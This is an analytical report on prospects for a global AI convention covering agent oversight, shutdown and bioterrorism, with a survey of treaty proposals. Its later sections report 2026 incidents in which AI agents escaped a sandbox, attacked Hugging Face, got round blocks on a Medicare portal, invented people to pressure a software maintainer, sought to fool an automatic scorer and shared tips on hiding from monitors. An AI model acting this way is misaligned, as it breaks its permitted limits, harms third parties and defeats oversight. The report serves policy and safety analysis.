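# A Global AI Convention: Rules for Agent Oversight, Shutdown and Bioterrorism, and the Obstacles to Them

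## What is meant by a global AI convention?

A global AI convention would be a legally binding treaty on artificial intelligence that any state could join. The question is whether governments could agree on one with rules for how people supervise AI agents, shut down AI systems, and keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. As of early December 2026, no global treaty sets such rules. AI agents are systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, program code or online accounts.

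States already have forums for discussing AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Mishra and Manger (2025) describe in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*. The panel writes assessments and the Dialogue meets for two days a year, but neither can oblige a government to do anything. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. At a UN summit there the same week, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, called agreement among 193 member states "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* In late November an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports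 47 abstentions, while Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports 42. The full Assembly votes on the draft in December, but if passed it will only be a recommendation. One group of states, the Council of Europe, did adopt a binding AI convention in 2024, but it focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, as InfoCom reported in *Παγκόσμια συμφωνία για το AI* (2024).

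A hypothetical case illustrates the gap. A company in one country builds an AI agent that buys supplies for businesses. The agent runs in a data centre in a second country, and a customer rents it to find cheaper medical goods. While searching for prices, the agent gets into the stock system of a hospital in a third country and overwrites the records, so the hospital cancels a week of operations. The third country's government wants to know who is accountable and who could have stopped the agent on the first day.

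### From a mandate to a rule in force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. A treaty can therefore be called a "convention", "protocol" or "agreement".

Before anyone drafts a convention, governments have to agree to negotiate one and decide what it will cover. This agreement, called the negotiating mandate, can take longer to reach than the text takes to draft. Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, have still not produced a commitment to write binding rules. They have gone on since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the interviewer Mark Leon Goldberg. In November 2026, seven countries proposed starting negotiations on a rule book, but the conference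 agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

Once they have a mandate, delegates draft a text and adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. By default, adoption requires the consent of every participating state. At an international conference, the Vienna Convention lets two thirds of the states present and voting adopt a text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The choice of forum matters because a conference could adopt an AI treaty over the objections of the United States or China, but a body working by consensus could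 not. The objectors could then stay out, and the treaty would lack the countries where the largest developers are.

States next sign the treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), signing most multilateral treaties shows only that a state intends to join, though the signatory must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state consents to the full duties by ratifying, which it does by depositing a formal instrument, for many treaties with the UN Secretary-General. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, and there is generally no deadline. A state that never signed can usually join in one step, by accession. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes how a provision applies to it, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation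 is incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

A treaty enters into force when it meets the condition set in its text, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. States adopted the agreement on marine life in the high seas on 19 June 2023. The United Nations treaty office recorded that the agreement met its condition on 19 September 2025 and would take effect on 17 January 2026, two years and seven months after adoption. The Vienna Convention took more than ten years, from May 1969 to January 1980. Even the shorter wait is long for a technology whose leading systems change within months.

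From that day the parties must perform the treaty in good faith, and they may not use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. But states owe these duties to each other, and an AI company is not a party to the treaty. The rules reach the company when its government passes a statute or attaches a condition to a licence, and then gives an agency the staff to check compliance. In the hospital case, the law of the company's own country would set the duties of the company that built the agent, and the law of the country where the data centre stands would set the data centre's. Those two laws could differ a lot while both governments claimed to be carrying out the same article.

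### A ban, a framework or a declaration

Treaties also differ in how much they settle at the start. A prohibition treaty forbids specific things, as the Mine Ban Convention of 1997 does with using, stockpiling, producing or transferring anti-personnel mines. A framework convention sets aims and institutions first and leaves the detailed duties to later treaties called protocols. For example, the UN climate convention of 1992 was followed by the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. A declaration sets out shared principles but creates no legal duty, like the ethical framework for AI that countries agreed in 2021 at UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency.

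A ban works best when everyone can recognise what is forbidden, as with a landmine, which an inspector can hold. Some AI rules might come close to this. Advocates speak of red lines, meaning behaviours or uses that states would prohibit outright, and a ban on giving an AI system control over the launch of nuclear weapons would be fairly clear. A ban on "an agent without adequate supervision" would work much less well, because whether an agent violated it would depend almost entirely on what counts as adequate.

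*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes the framework model as a two-step process in which states first accept loosely specified obligations and then specify them through protocols. An essay on Völkerrechtsblog, a site on international law, recommends this structure for AI so that duties can grow as consensus permits. The drawback is that a state can join the framework but reject a protocol with more demanding obligations. The United States, the standard example, ratified the UN climate convention but never the Kyoto Protocol. Drafters can partly address this by requiring states to accept some protocols when they join. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, another framework treaty, requires each state to accept at least two protocols of its choice.

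A declaration is the quickest of these instruments to agree on because no parliament has to approve it. If the three countries in the hospital case had signed only a declaration on responsible AI, the injured government could quote it in a letter of complaint but could not claim a breach of law.

### Agents, frontier models, open weights and compute

Whatever its form, a convention needs definitions, and the basic terms of AI do not correspond neatly to the things governments know how to license. The *model* is the trained system, and the *agent* is a model together with its tools, permissions and task. The purchasing agent in the hospital case might combine one company's model, a second company's software for browsing and paying, and the customer's passwords. A duty placed on "the developer" could therefore lead to disputes over which company that is.

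A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 and no longer is, so a treaty that listed models by name would be out of date before it entered into force. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. If the hospital's purchasing agent ran on a downloaded model, the company that trained the model could not cut it off, because the copy would be on machines the company does not control and may not know about.

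Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. If a site runs 10,000 chips for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds), and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the total is 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.6 × 10^6, or roughly 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Treaty drafters like this measure because it gives them a number to write into an article. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft built around it, which would ban developing AI systems above an agreed threshold.

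The number covers little of what happens after training, though. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) point out in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* that models typically need many times more computing power to train than to run. Whoever has trained one capable system can therefore run many copies of it. A cap on training would not affect the purchasing agent if its model fell below the threshold, and it would not limit how many copies of a lawful model could run.

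### Why one rule will not fit all three subjects

Supervising agents is mostly a matter of how someone runs a product day to day, including what the agent may access, who monitors it and who can correct it. Governments have experience with such rules. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, observes that regulators have generally fitted AI into existing law as a tool, with people making the final decisions and bearing responsibility. He adds that this approach works only while AI systems stay within the boundaries people set, and that developers' reports in July 2026 of models trying to escape restricted environments put that in doubt. Because states run agents too, an international rule would also face a problem that ordinary product law does not. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists as one hurdle to any such agreement the intrusiveness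 of monitoring how states deploy and direct their own agents.

Shutdown is different because it concerns a capacity that may go unused for years. A government could report perfect compliance without ever having switched anything off, and nobody would learn whether the switch worked until a test or an emergency. Shutdown can also mean stopping a single agent's run, withdrawing a deployed model from all its users, halting a training run, or cutting the power to a whole computing site, and usually a different person can do each. In the hospital case, the customer could end the run, the developer could perhaps block the model, and the data centre could turn off the machines, which would also stop its other customers' work. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention that deactivation might be hard when agents are part of important systems such as financial markets, or when they copy themselves faster than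 their operators can shut them down.

Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a pathogen or toxin by a non-state actor who intends harm. A supervision rule depends on operators who want to comply or at least fear a fine, and bioterrorists do neither. No treaty binds them directly, including the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties are states. But states can oblige one another to control the things a bioterrorist would need, such as access to an AI model that would help him. Cass-Beggs and colleagues worry that AI together with advanced biotechnology could let a wider range of actors engineer new pathogens. If that is right, a bioterrorism rule has to work in every country where such a person could get help, whereas a supervision rule does some good even if only the few countries with large AI developers adopt it.

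Separate treaties may therefore make more sense than a single text. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, aims only to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence. Even for this one aim, its drafters expect different treaties to cover different aspects.

### Who would owe what to whom

Without a treaty, the injured country in the hospital case has little legal recourse. Its courts can rule against the developer and the data centre, but both are abroad. Under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states, as the International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. That rule is hard to apply here because the government of the country with the data centre had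 probably never heard of the agent.

Now suppose that all three countries are parties to a convention with articles on supervision and shutdown. The developer's country would owe the others a law requiring its companies to build agents that people can watch and correct. The country with the data centre would owe them a working way to stop an agent on request. The injured country might have to report the harm promptly and share its evidence. Whether any country had broken the treaty would depend on the wording. Governments will much prefer a duty to pass a sound law and supervise companies with care, which the developer's country could have met and still produced the agent that wrecked the records. Victims will prefer a duty to *ensure* that no agent causes such harm abroad, under which the harm alone might be a breach.

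The weak point is the country with the data centre, which may not have joined the AI convention, or may have joined only partly. Its duties under the Vienna Convention would vary as follows.

| Position of the country with the data centre | What it owes the injured country under the treaty |
|---|---|
| It never joined | Nothing, since a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without its consent |
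| It signed but has not ratified | To refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose |
| It ratified, but the treaty took effect for it only after the incident | Normally nothing for this incident, since treaties do not reach back in time |
| It ratified with a valid reservation against the shutdown article, and the injured country accepted this | Every duty except those under that article |
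| It is a full party | Every duty in the text |

Silence can count as acceptance of a reservation, normally after twelve months, so the injured country might have given up its claim without noticing. A country with cheap electricity and many data centres has a commercial reason to prefer one of the upper rows. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that governments may be unable to protect their citizens from such cross-border risks unless they cooperate. They suggest that a core group could begin, as long as the rules eventually apply to everyone. Until the rules did, the injured country could hold the developer's government to its promises but might be unable to oblige anyone to turn off the machines.

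The customer who gave the instruction may live in a fourth country that has no AI industry and no particular reason to have joined the treaty. The hospital is not a state, so the treaty would ordinarily give it no direct rights. To recover its losses, it would have to find a national court willing to hear its claim, unless the parties had also promised to open their courts to foreign victims.

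## What have its proponents proposed?

Most people who call for an AI treaty have not written one. The few who have drafted treaty articles mainly fear that AI systems will escape human control, so their texts deal with how developers train models and contain little about agents or biological weapons. Other proponents want audits, joint laboratories or bans on particular uses. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own requests to the UN Security Council.

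### Caps on training compute

In November 2023, Miotti drafted an early proposal to cap compute, the "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". The cap was 10^21 FLOP, according to a review of such proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the cap. They would also write and test emergency plans and protect whistleblowers, but they would still have to negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the treaty. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* also called for compute limits, which would fall over time because better algorithms get more out of each operation.

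Proponents have never agreed on a threshold for training compute. Scholefield and colleagues list treaty proposals with thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and President Biden's order on AI required developers to report training above 10^26. The treaty proposals are mostly stricter than these rules, because their thresholds are lower and some would ban what the rules only regulate.

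The most detailed text comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed that every party prevent the building of superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so the working duties attach to quantities:

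- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may add more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to a model that existed before the agreement.
- Training above 10^22 FLOP but below these limits requires advance notice, disclosure of the code and data, and approval.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days.

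The draft would presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent.

These limits are strict. The site with 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 existing models above 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models, partly because many are open-weight and nobody can recall them. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms will make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable each year.

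The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s, used efficiently, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, reaching 10^22 FLOP takes a week and reaching 10^24 takes two years, which makes secret training above the main cap impractically slow. The chip limit does less to enforce the cap on further training of old models, because the same 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. A patient group could manage that without using a monitored site.

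Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After four years, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22, which 16 chips could perform in nine days. They would therefore also restrict research, including work on better general training methods, training spread across unmonitored sites, and faster AI chips. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the compute limits meaningful.

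The United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a Portuguese-language model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the training in writing. The drafters expect the two powers to draw other states in with security, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. States that stayed out would find it very hard to buy AI chips.

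Inspectors would track chips from the factory onward and check what their owners use them for. If a state broke the rules, the parties would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the forbidden project by other means.

Scher and colleagues believed this would work technically if governments adopted it at once, though they saw no political will to do so. The technical claim may no longer hold, because it assumed that the models of August 2025 could not speed up AI research much just by running. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion article, describes AI development as already accelerated by "recursive self-improvement", or AI systems helping to build better ones. If that is right, allowing people to keep running existing models leaves a large gap. Closing it would require controls on running models, which the drafters describe as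 more invasive than controls on training.

### Audits and levels of risk

The "conditional AI safety treaty" that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 also starts from a compute threshold, but development could continue past it. Crossing the threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

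The Existential Risk Observatory, the non-profit where two of the three authors work, published a shorter version, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once the institutes decided that AI had come too close to escaping human control. The developer would therefore face the first consequence, having to stop its training run. If a government ignored the institutes, the Observatory relies on the other signatories' own interest in checking one another and preventing uncontrollable AI from being built anywhere.

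The plan depends on the institutes recognising the danger in time, and tests are not yet good enough for that. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's results, and that Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Specialists also disagree about who should have to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's proposal for tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers show that their models are safe.

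The two summaries of the conditional treaty suggest different answers to what happens when the institutes are unsure whether a training run is safe. One describes a duty to halt "potentially unsafe" training, which suggests that the run would stop. The other describes a power to pause if risks "are unacceptable", which suggests that the run would continue until the institutes were convinced that they are. Given the state of testing, the institutes would be unsure in many cases, so the treaty's final wording could determine how much training it stops.

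Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a framework convention, published in 2024 by the Canadian think tank CIGI, that uses levels of risk instead of a compute threshold. In Scholefield and colleagues' summary, an international joint laboratory would develop the models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. Evaluations would determine whether a developer could continue with a model or release it. Villalobos and Maas note that framework conventions also leave the means of implementation to later protocols. A government that joined at the first stage would therefore not yet know how the others would check its conduct or what consequences a breach would bring.

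Risk levels describe what people are worried about, and they would cover a dangerous model even if it took little compute to train. However, a regulator would have to judge the risk before training begins. Scher and colleagues say they too would rather limit what models can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities in advance. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, also in the review, has a similar structure based on compute. It reserves training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and bans it completely above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

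Some international lawyers still advocate this kind of regulation. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

### Red lines and a missed deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. A research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety coordinated the campaign, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN to Establish Binding Global AI Safeguards by 2026*. The newspaper lists possible bans on lethal autonomous weapons, self-replicating AI systems and AI in nuclear command. The campaign's own examples also include AI that helps people develop weapons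 of mass destruction, and systems that people could not immediately switch off after losing control of them.

The call does not propose a specific legal framework. Governments would have to choose the supervising body, decide how to check compliance, set the penalties and define the forbidden behaviour. For example, an operator may set up an ordinary agent to start several copies of itself to finish a task sooner. A ban on self-replication would need wording that distinguishes this from an agent copying itself onto a server its operator does not control.

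Governments have almost certainly missed the deadline. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that on 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was still asking the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines. They had not agreed on any by early December, and even the much older talks on autonomous weapons had still not produced a binding text.

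Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, both supported the call. In September they argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Those two precedents would lead to quite different treaties. Nuclear safeguards depend on inspectors who visit sites and account for material, while the international health rules rely much more on governments to report outbreaks. MIRI's drafters followed the nuclear model.

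Other appeals that year urged governments to start acting on AI. An open letter in March 2026 called for a special session of the UN General Assembly on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people (Club of Rome, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session*, 2026). In September, Koh and Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that, given the warnings from technology companies' own leaders, international legal work to regulate AI is urgently needed.

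### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September 2026 several of those leaders spoke to the UN Security Council, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that some AI agents from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to promote technical ways of making AI safe by design.

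Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. He also wanted fast incident reports and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share newly found weaknesses. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them with human intentions, monitor them and keep them safe. Like Miotti and Wasil, he would put the burden of proof on companies. But Altman was describing how companies should behave, and a treaty would also have to specify who judges the evidence.

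Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested three areas for cooperation. The first was narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify one another's commitments. The third was common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, along with notification of incidents that matter to global security.

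Clement Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was attacked by an autonomous AI agent in July, offered the most concrete idea about agents. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. In the hospital case, a trace could show investigators what the customer had asked for and how the agent got into the stock system.

All four speakers wanted better reporting of incidents. This is probably the easiest request to grant, since a government can report an accident without limiting its own industry. It would also help the drafters of later rules, who now rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose. But reporting only begins after something has gone wrong, and none of the requests reported by Xinhua would cap training. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, responded the next day in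 *Statement* (2026). He welcomed the calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but wrote that the urgency of the situation requires practical solutions.

### Which subjects have a text

The proposals cover agents, shutdown and biological misuse very unevenly.

| Proposal | AI agents | Shutdown | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap, 2023 (Miotti) | Covered only through the cap on training | Emergency plans that states write and test | No separate rule among the main provisions |
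| Framework convention, 2024 (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | Named as a risk; details left to protocols | No development above "unacceptable" risk | Named as a risk; details left to protocols |
| Conditional treaty, March 2025 (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audits of models, security and governance | Safety institutes can pause development | Named as a risk that audits could address |
| Red Lines call, September 2025 | Ban on self-replication | Ban on systems that people cannot switch off | Ban on AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction |
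| MIRI draft, November 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | No rules for supervising an agent at work | Articles on pausing training and powering off chips | No dedicated article; the halt is meant to reduce misuse |
| Security Council speakers, September 2026 (Xinhua) | Human control, testing standards, agent traces | No specific mechanism | Ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |

Shutdown has the most developed treaty language, but only for training runs and computing sites. In the MIRI draft, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour. If inspectors cannot tell what a set of AI chips is doing, the owner must power the chips off, and someone must keep checking that they stay off. These clauses would not help the government in the hospital case, which wanted to stop one agent running on a lawful model in an ordinary data centre. The proposals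 have no comparable articles on ending an agent's run or withdrawing a model from its users.

There are principles for overseeing agents and a few promising ideas, such as Delangue's traces, but nobody has turned them into convention articles on what an agent may access or who must be able to correct it.

The ban on biological misuse also still lacks detail. Amodei's version is a single sentence that does not specify what a government would have to require of a company or of someone who publishes an open-weight model. Compute caps do not fill this gap, because someone could try to remove an open-weight model's safeguards with a small training run. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7, or 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than 1/2,000 of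 the compute at which the MIRI draft would require notice.

So the most precise text covers a halt that few governments are likely to accept soon, while no text exists for the ban that Amodei thought every country could support. One reason may be that MIRI's drafters, as they say on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which carries a version of their text, are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. They set out to prevent one particular catastrophe, whereas a diplomat looking for common ground would probably have started with a different proposal.

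### Halting or regulating

Proponents disagree mainly about whether states should stop development of the most capable AI now, or supervise it and stop it only when they see a danger.

Scher and colleagues want a halt now because they doubt that anyone would recognise the last safe moment to stop. Developers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, and once someone has trained a model that is dangerous simply to run, limits on training come too late. They think licensing would not solve this, because regulators know no better than companies how to give a superhuman system acceptable goals. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had been solving such problems successfully for several years. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough.

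They acknowledge that under a halt, people would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse the powers to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse than the risk of such abuse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. A halt would also have to be nearly universal to work. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

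The case for regulating AI rather than halting its development starts with what a halt would sacrifice. Amodei told the Security Council about a molecular discovery by Anthropic that he said might lead to new gene therapies. An early halt would prevent some discoveries like this. It might also hurt safety research. If AI systems could do much of the work of making their successors safe, a short pause at the right moment might be enough, but a halt now would stop anyone from building those systems. Scher and colleagues reply that early versions may not be good enough at the research or may not be trustworthy, though both sides are making predictions.

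Regulation also requires less of governments at the start. A president who doubts that AI could kill everyone can still sign a conditional treaty, because it halts development only if the institutes find a serious danger. Scholefield and colleagues add that states could implement some of the measures they propose immediately and adapt the rest as research advances. The forum post *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* says that MIRI's drafts "won't go anywhere" and so will not determine the contents of any real treaty. It still supports a treaty, and says the missing technical detail is no obstacle to negotiating one.

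Amodei's position is somewhere between the camps. Common Dreams describes his September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", as a call for a global slowdown, but he did not ask the Security Council to limit training.

Much of this depends on whether warnings come early enough to act on, and the attack on Hugging Face offers evidence for both sides. Regulators can point out that the dangerous behaviour appeared before it caused a catastrophe, and that companies and governments could respond. Advocates of a halt can answer that, according to Common Dreams, OpenAI's agents carried on the attack for days and nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm. Bengio's remark that some agents try to evade detection supports a halt more clearly. A conditional treaty relies on tests, so a system that hides its abilities from testers could keep it from ever taking effect.

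The two camps could still begin with similar steps. Scher and colleagues propose to build up to their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between states, and much of what the speakers asked of the Security Council would fit there. But on Scher and colleagues' own figures, if governments spent three years on the early stages while algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP to give the same protection. An owner of 16 unmonitored chips could reach that lower cap in 27 days.

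## What could it require for the oversight of AI agents?

There are no draft articles on supervising agents, so the best guide to what such articles would have to cover is the incidents of summer 2026. The organisations that ran the agents published fairly detailed accounts of what went wrong and when somebody noticed.

### Three incidents in one summer

In July OpenAI used a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in an environment closed off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full abilities. Agents reached the internet anyway on 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private collections of its code.

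Three outside researchers later spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer.

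Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. It connected the attack with its agents only on 20 July, although it had several earlier chances to find out. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests two days later.

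That attack involved two American companies, but when OpenAI then reviewed its earlier runs, it found a case involving a foreign government. An agent researching public spending on medicine had got round blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The delay angered the government more. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal 83 days later, on 10 September. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email,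 according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The third case happened inside a government. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and cautions that it saw only a few events under very specific conditions.

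### Borrowing from Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the obvious text to copy. It requires that systems the Act classes as high-risk can be effectively overseen by people "during the period in which they are in use". The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and notice when they are trusting it too readily. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

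Two of these phrases would need to change for agents. All three incidents happened in training or testing, when people would not ordinarily call the system "in use". A convention could instead apply whenever a model is connected to tools, and OpenAI now wants its own monitoring to cover the same cases. Australia is considering a similar extension. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six duties under discussion, including one to maintain safety controls at every stage of development and deployment.

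The other problem with Article 14 is the word "output", which fits a system that advises a person, such as one that scores loan applications for a bank clerk who can ignore the score. An agent's output is often an action it has already taken. In the hospital case, the purchasing agent had overwritten the stock records before anyone could override it. Most controls on an agent therefore have to work before it acts.

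The convention should also say that its duties cover a government's own agencies. If AISI's agent had succeeded in damaging a system abroad, the injured state's complaint would have been against Britain itself rather than a company.

### What an agent may reach, and whose agent it is

AISI had left its agents connected to the open internet so that they could download tools. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's digital intelligence agency, gives similar advice on AI in general, warning that excessive system access can open new routes for attackers.

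A permissions duty would make this advice law. Before starting an agent, the operator would list which systems it may read, which it may change and how much money it may spend, and would block everything else with technical controls the agent cannot alter. The purchasing agent could still have read price lists and placed orders up to a limit, but its operator's software would have stopped it from writing to anyone else's database.

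An inspector could compare the permissions an agent holds with those it has used in the past month. If it holds 200 and has used 12, the operator has probably not considered which ones it needs. The inspector could also try to reach forbidden addresses from inside the agent's environment and count how many attempts succeed. This second test matters more because a list of permissions can look perfect and still be wrong. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, and the company would have reported that correctly on a form, but the agents could reach shared services that were connected to the internet. An operator could also formally comply by permitting "any system needed for the task", which permits nearly everything.

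Permissions are of limited use to an outsider who finds an unknown agent in their system and wants to identify its owner. In the spring and early summer of 2026, agents filled a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers with tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts. Fortune (2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Those names were a clue, but anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher", and the wiki's moderators had even less evidence of who ran the other half.

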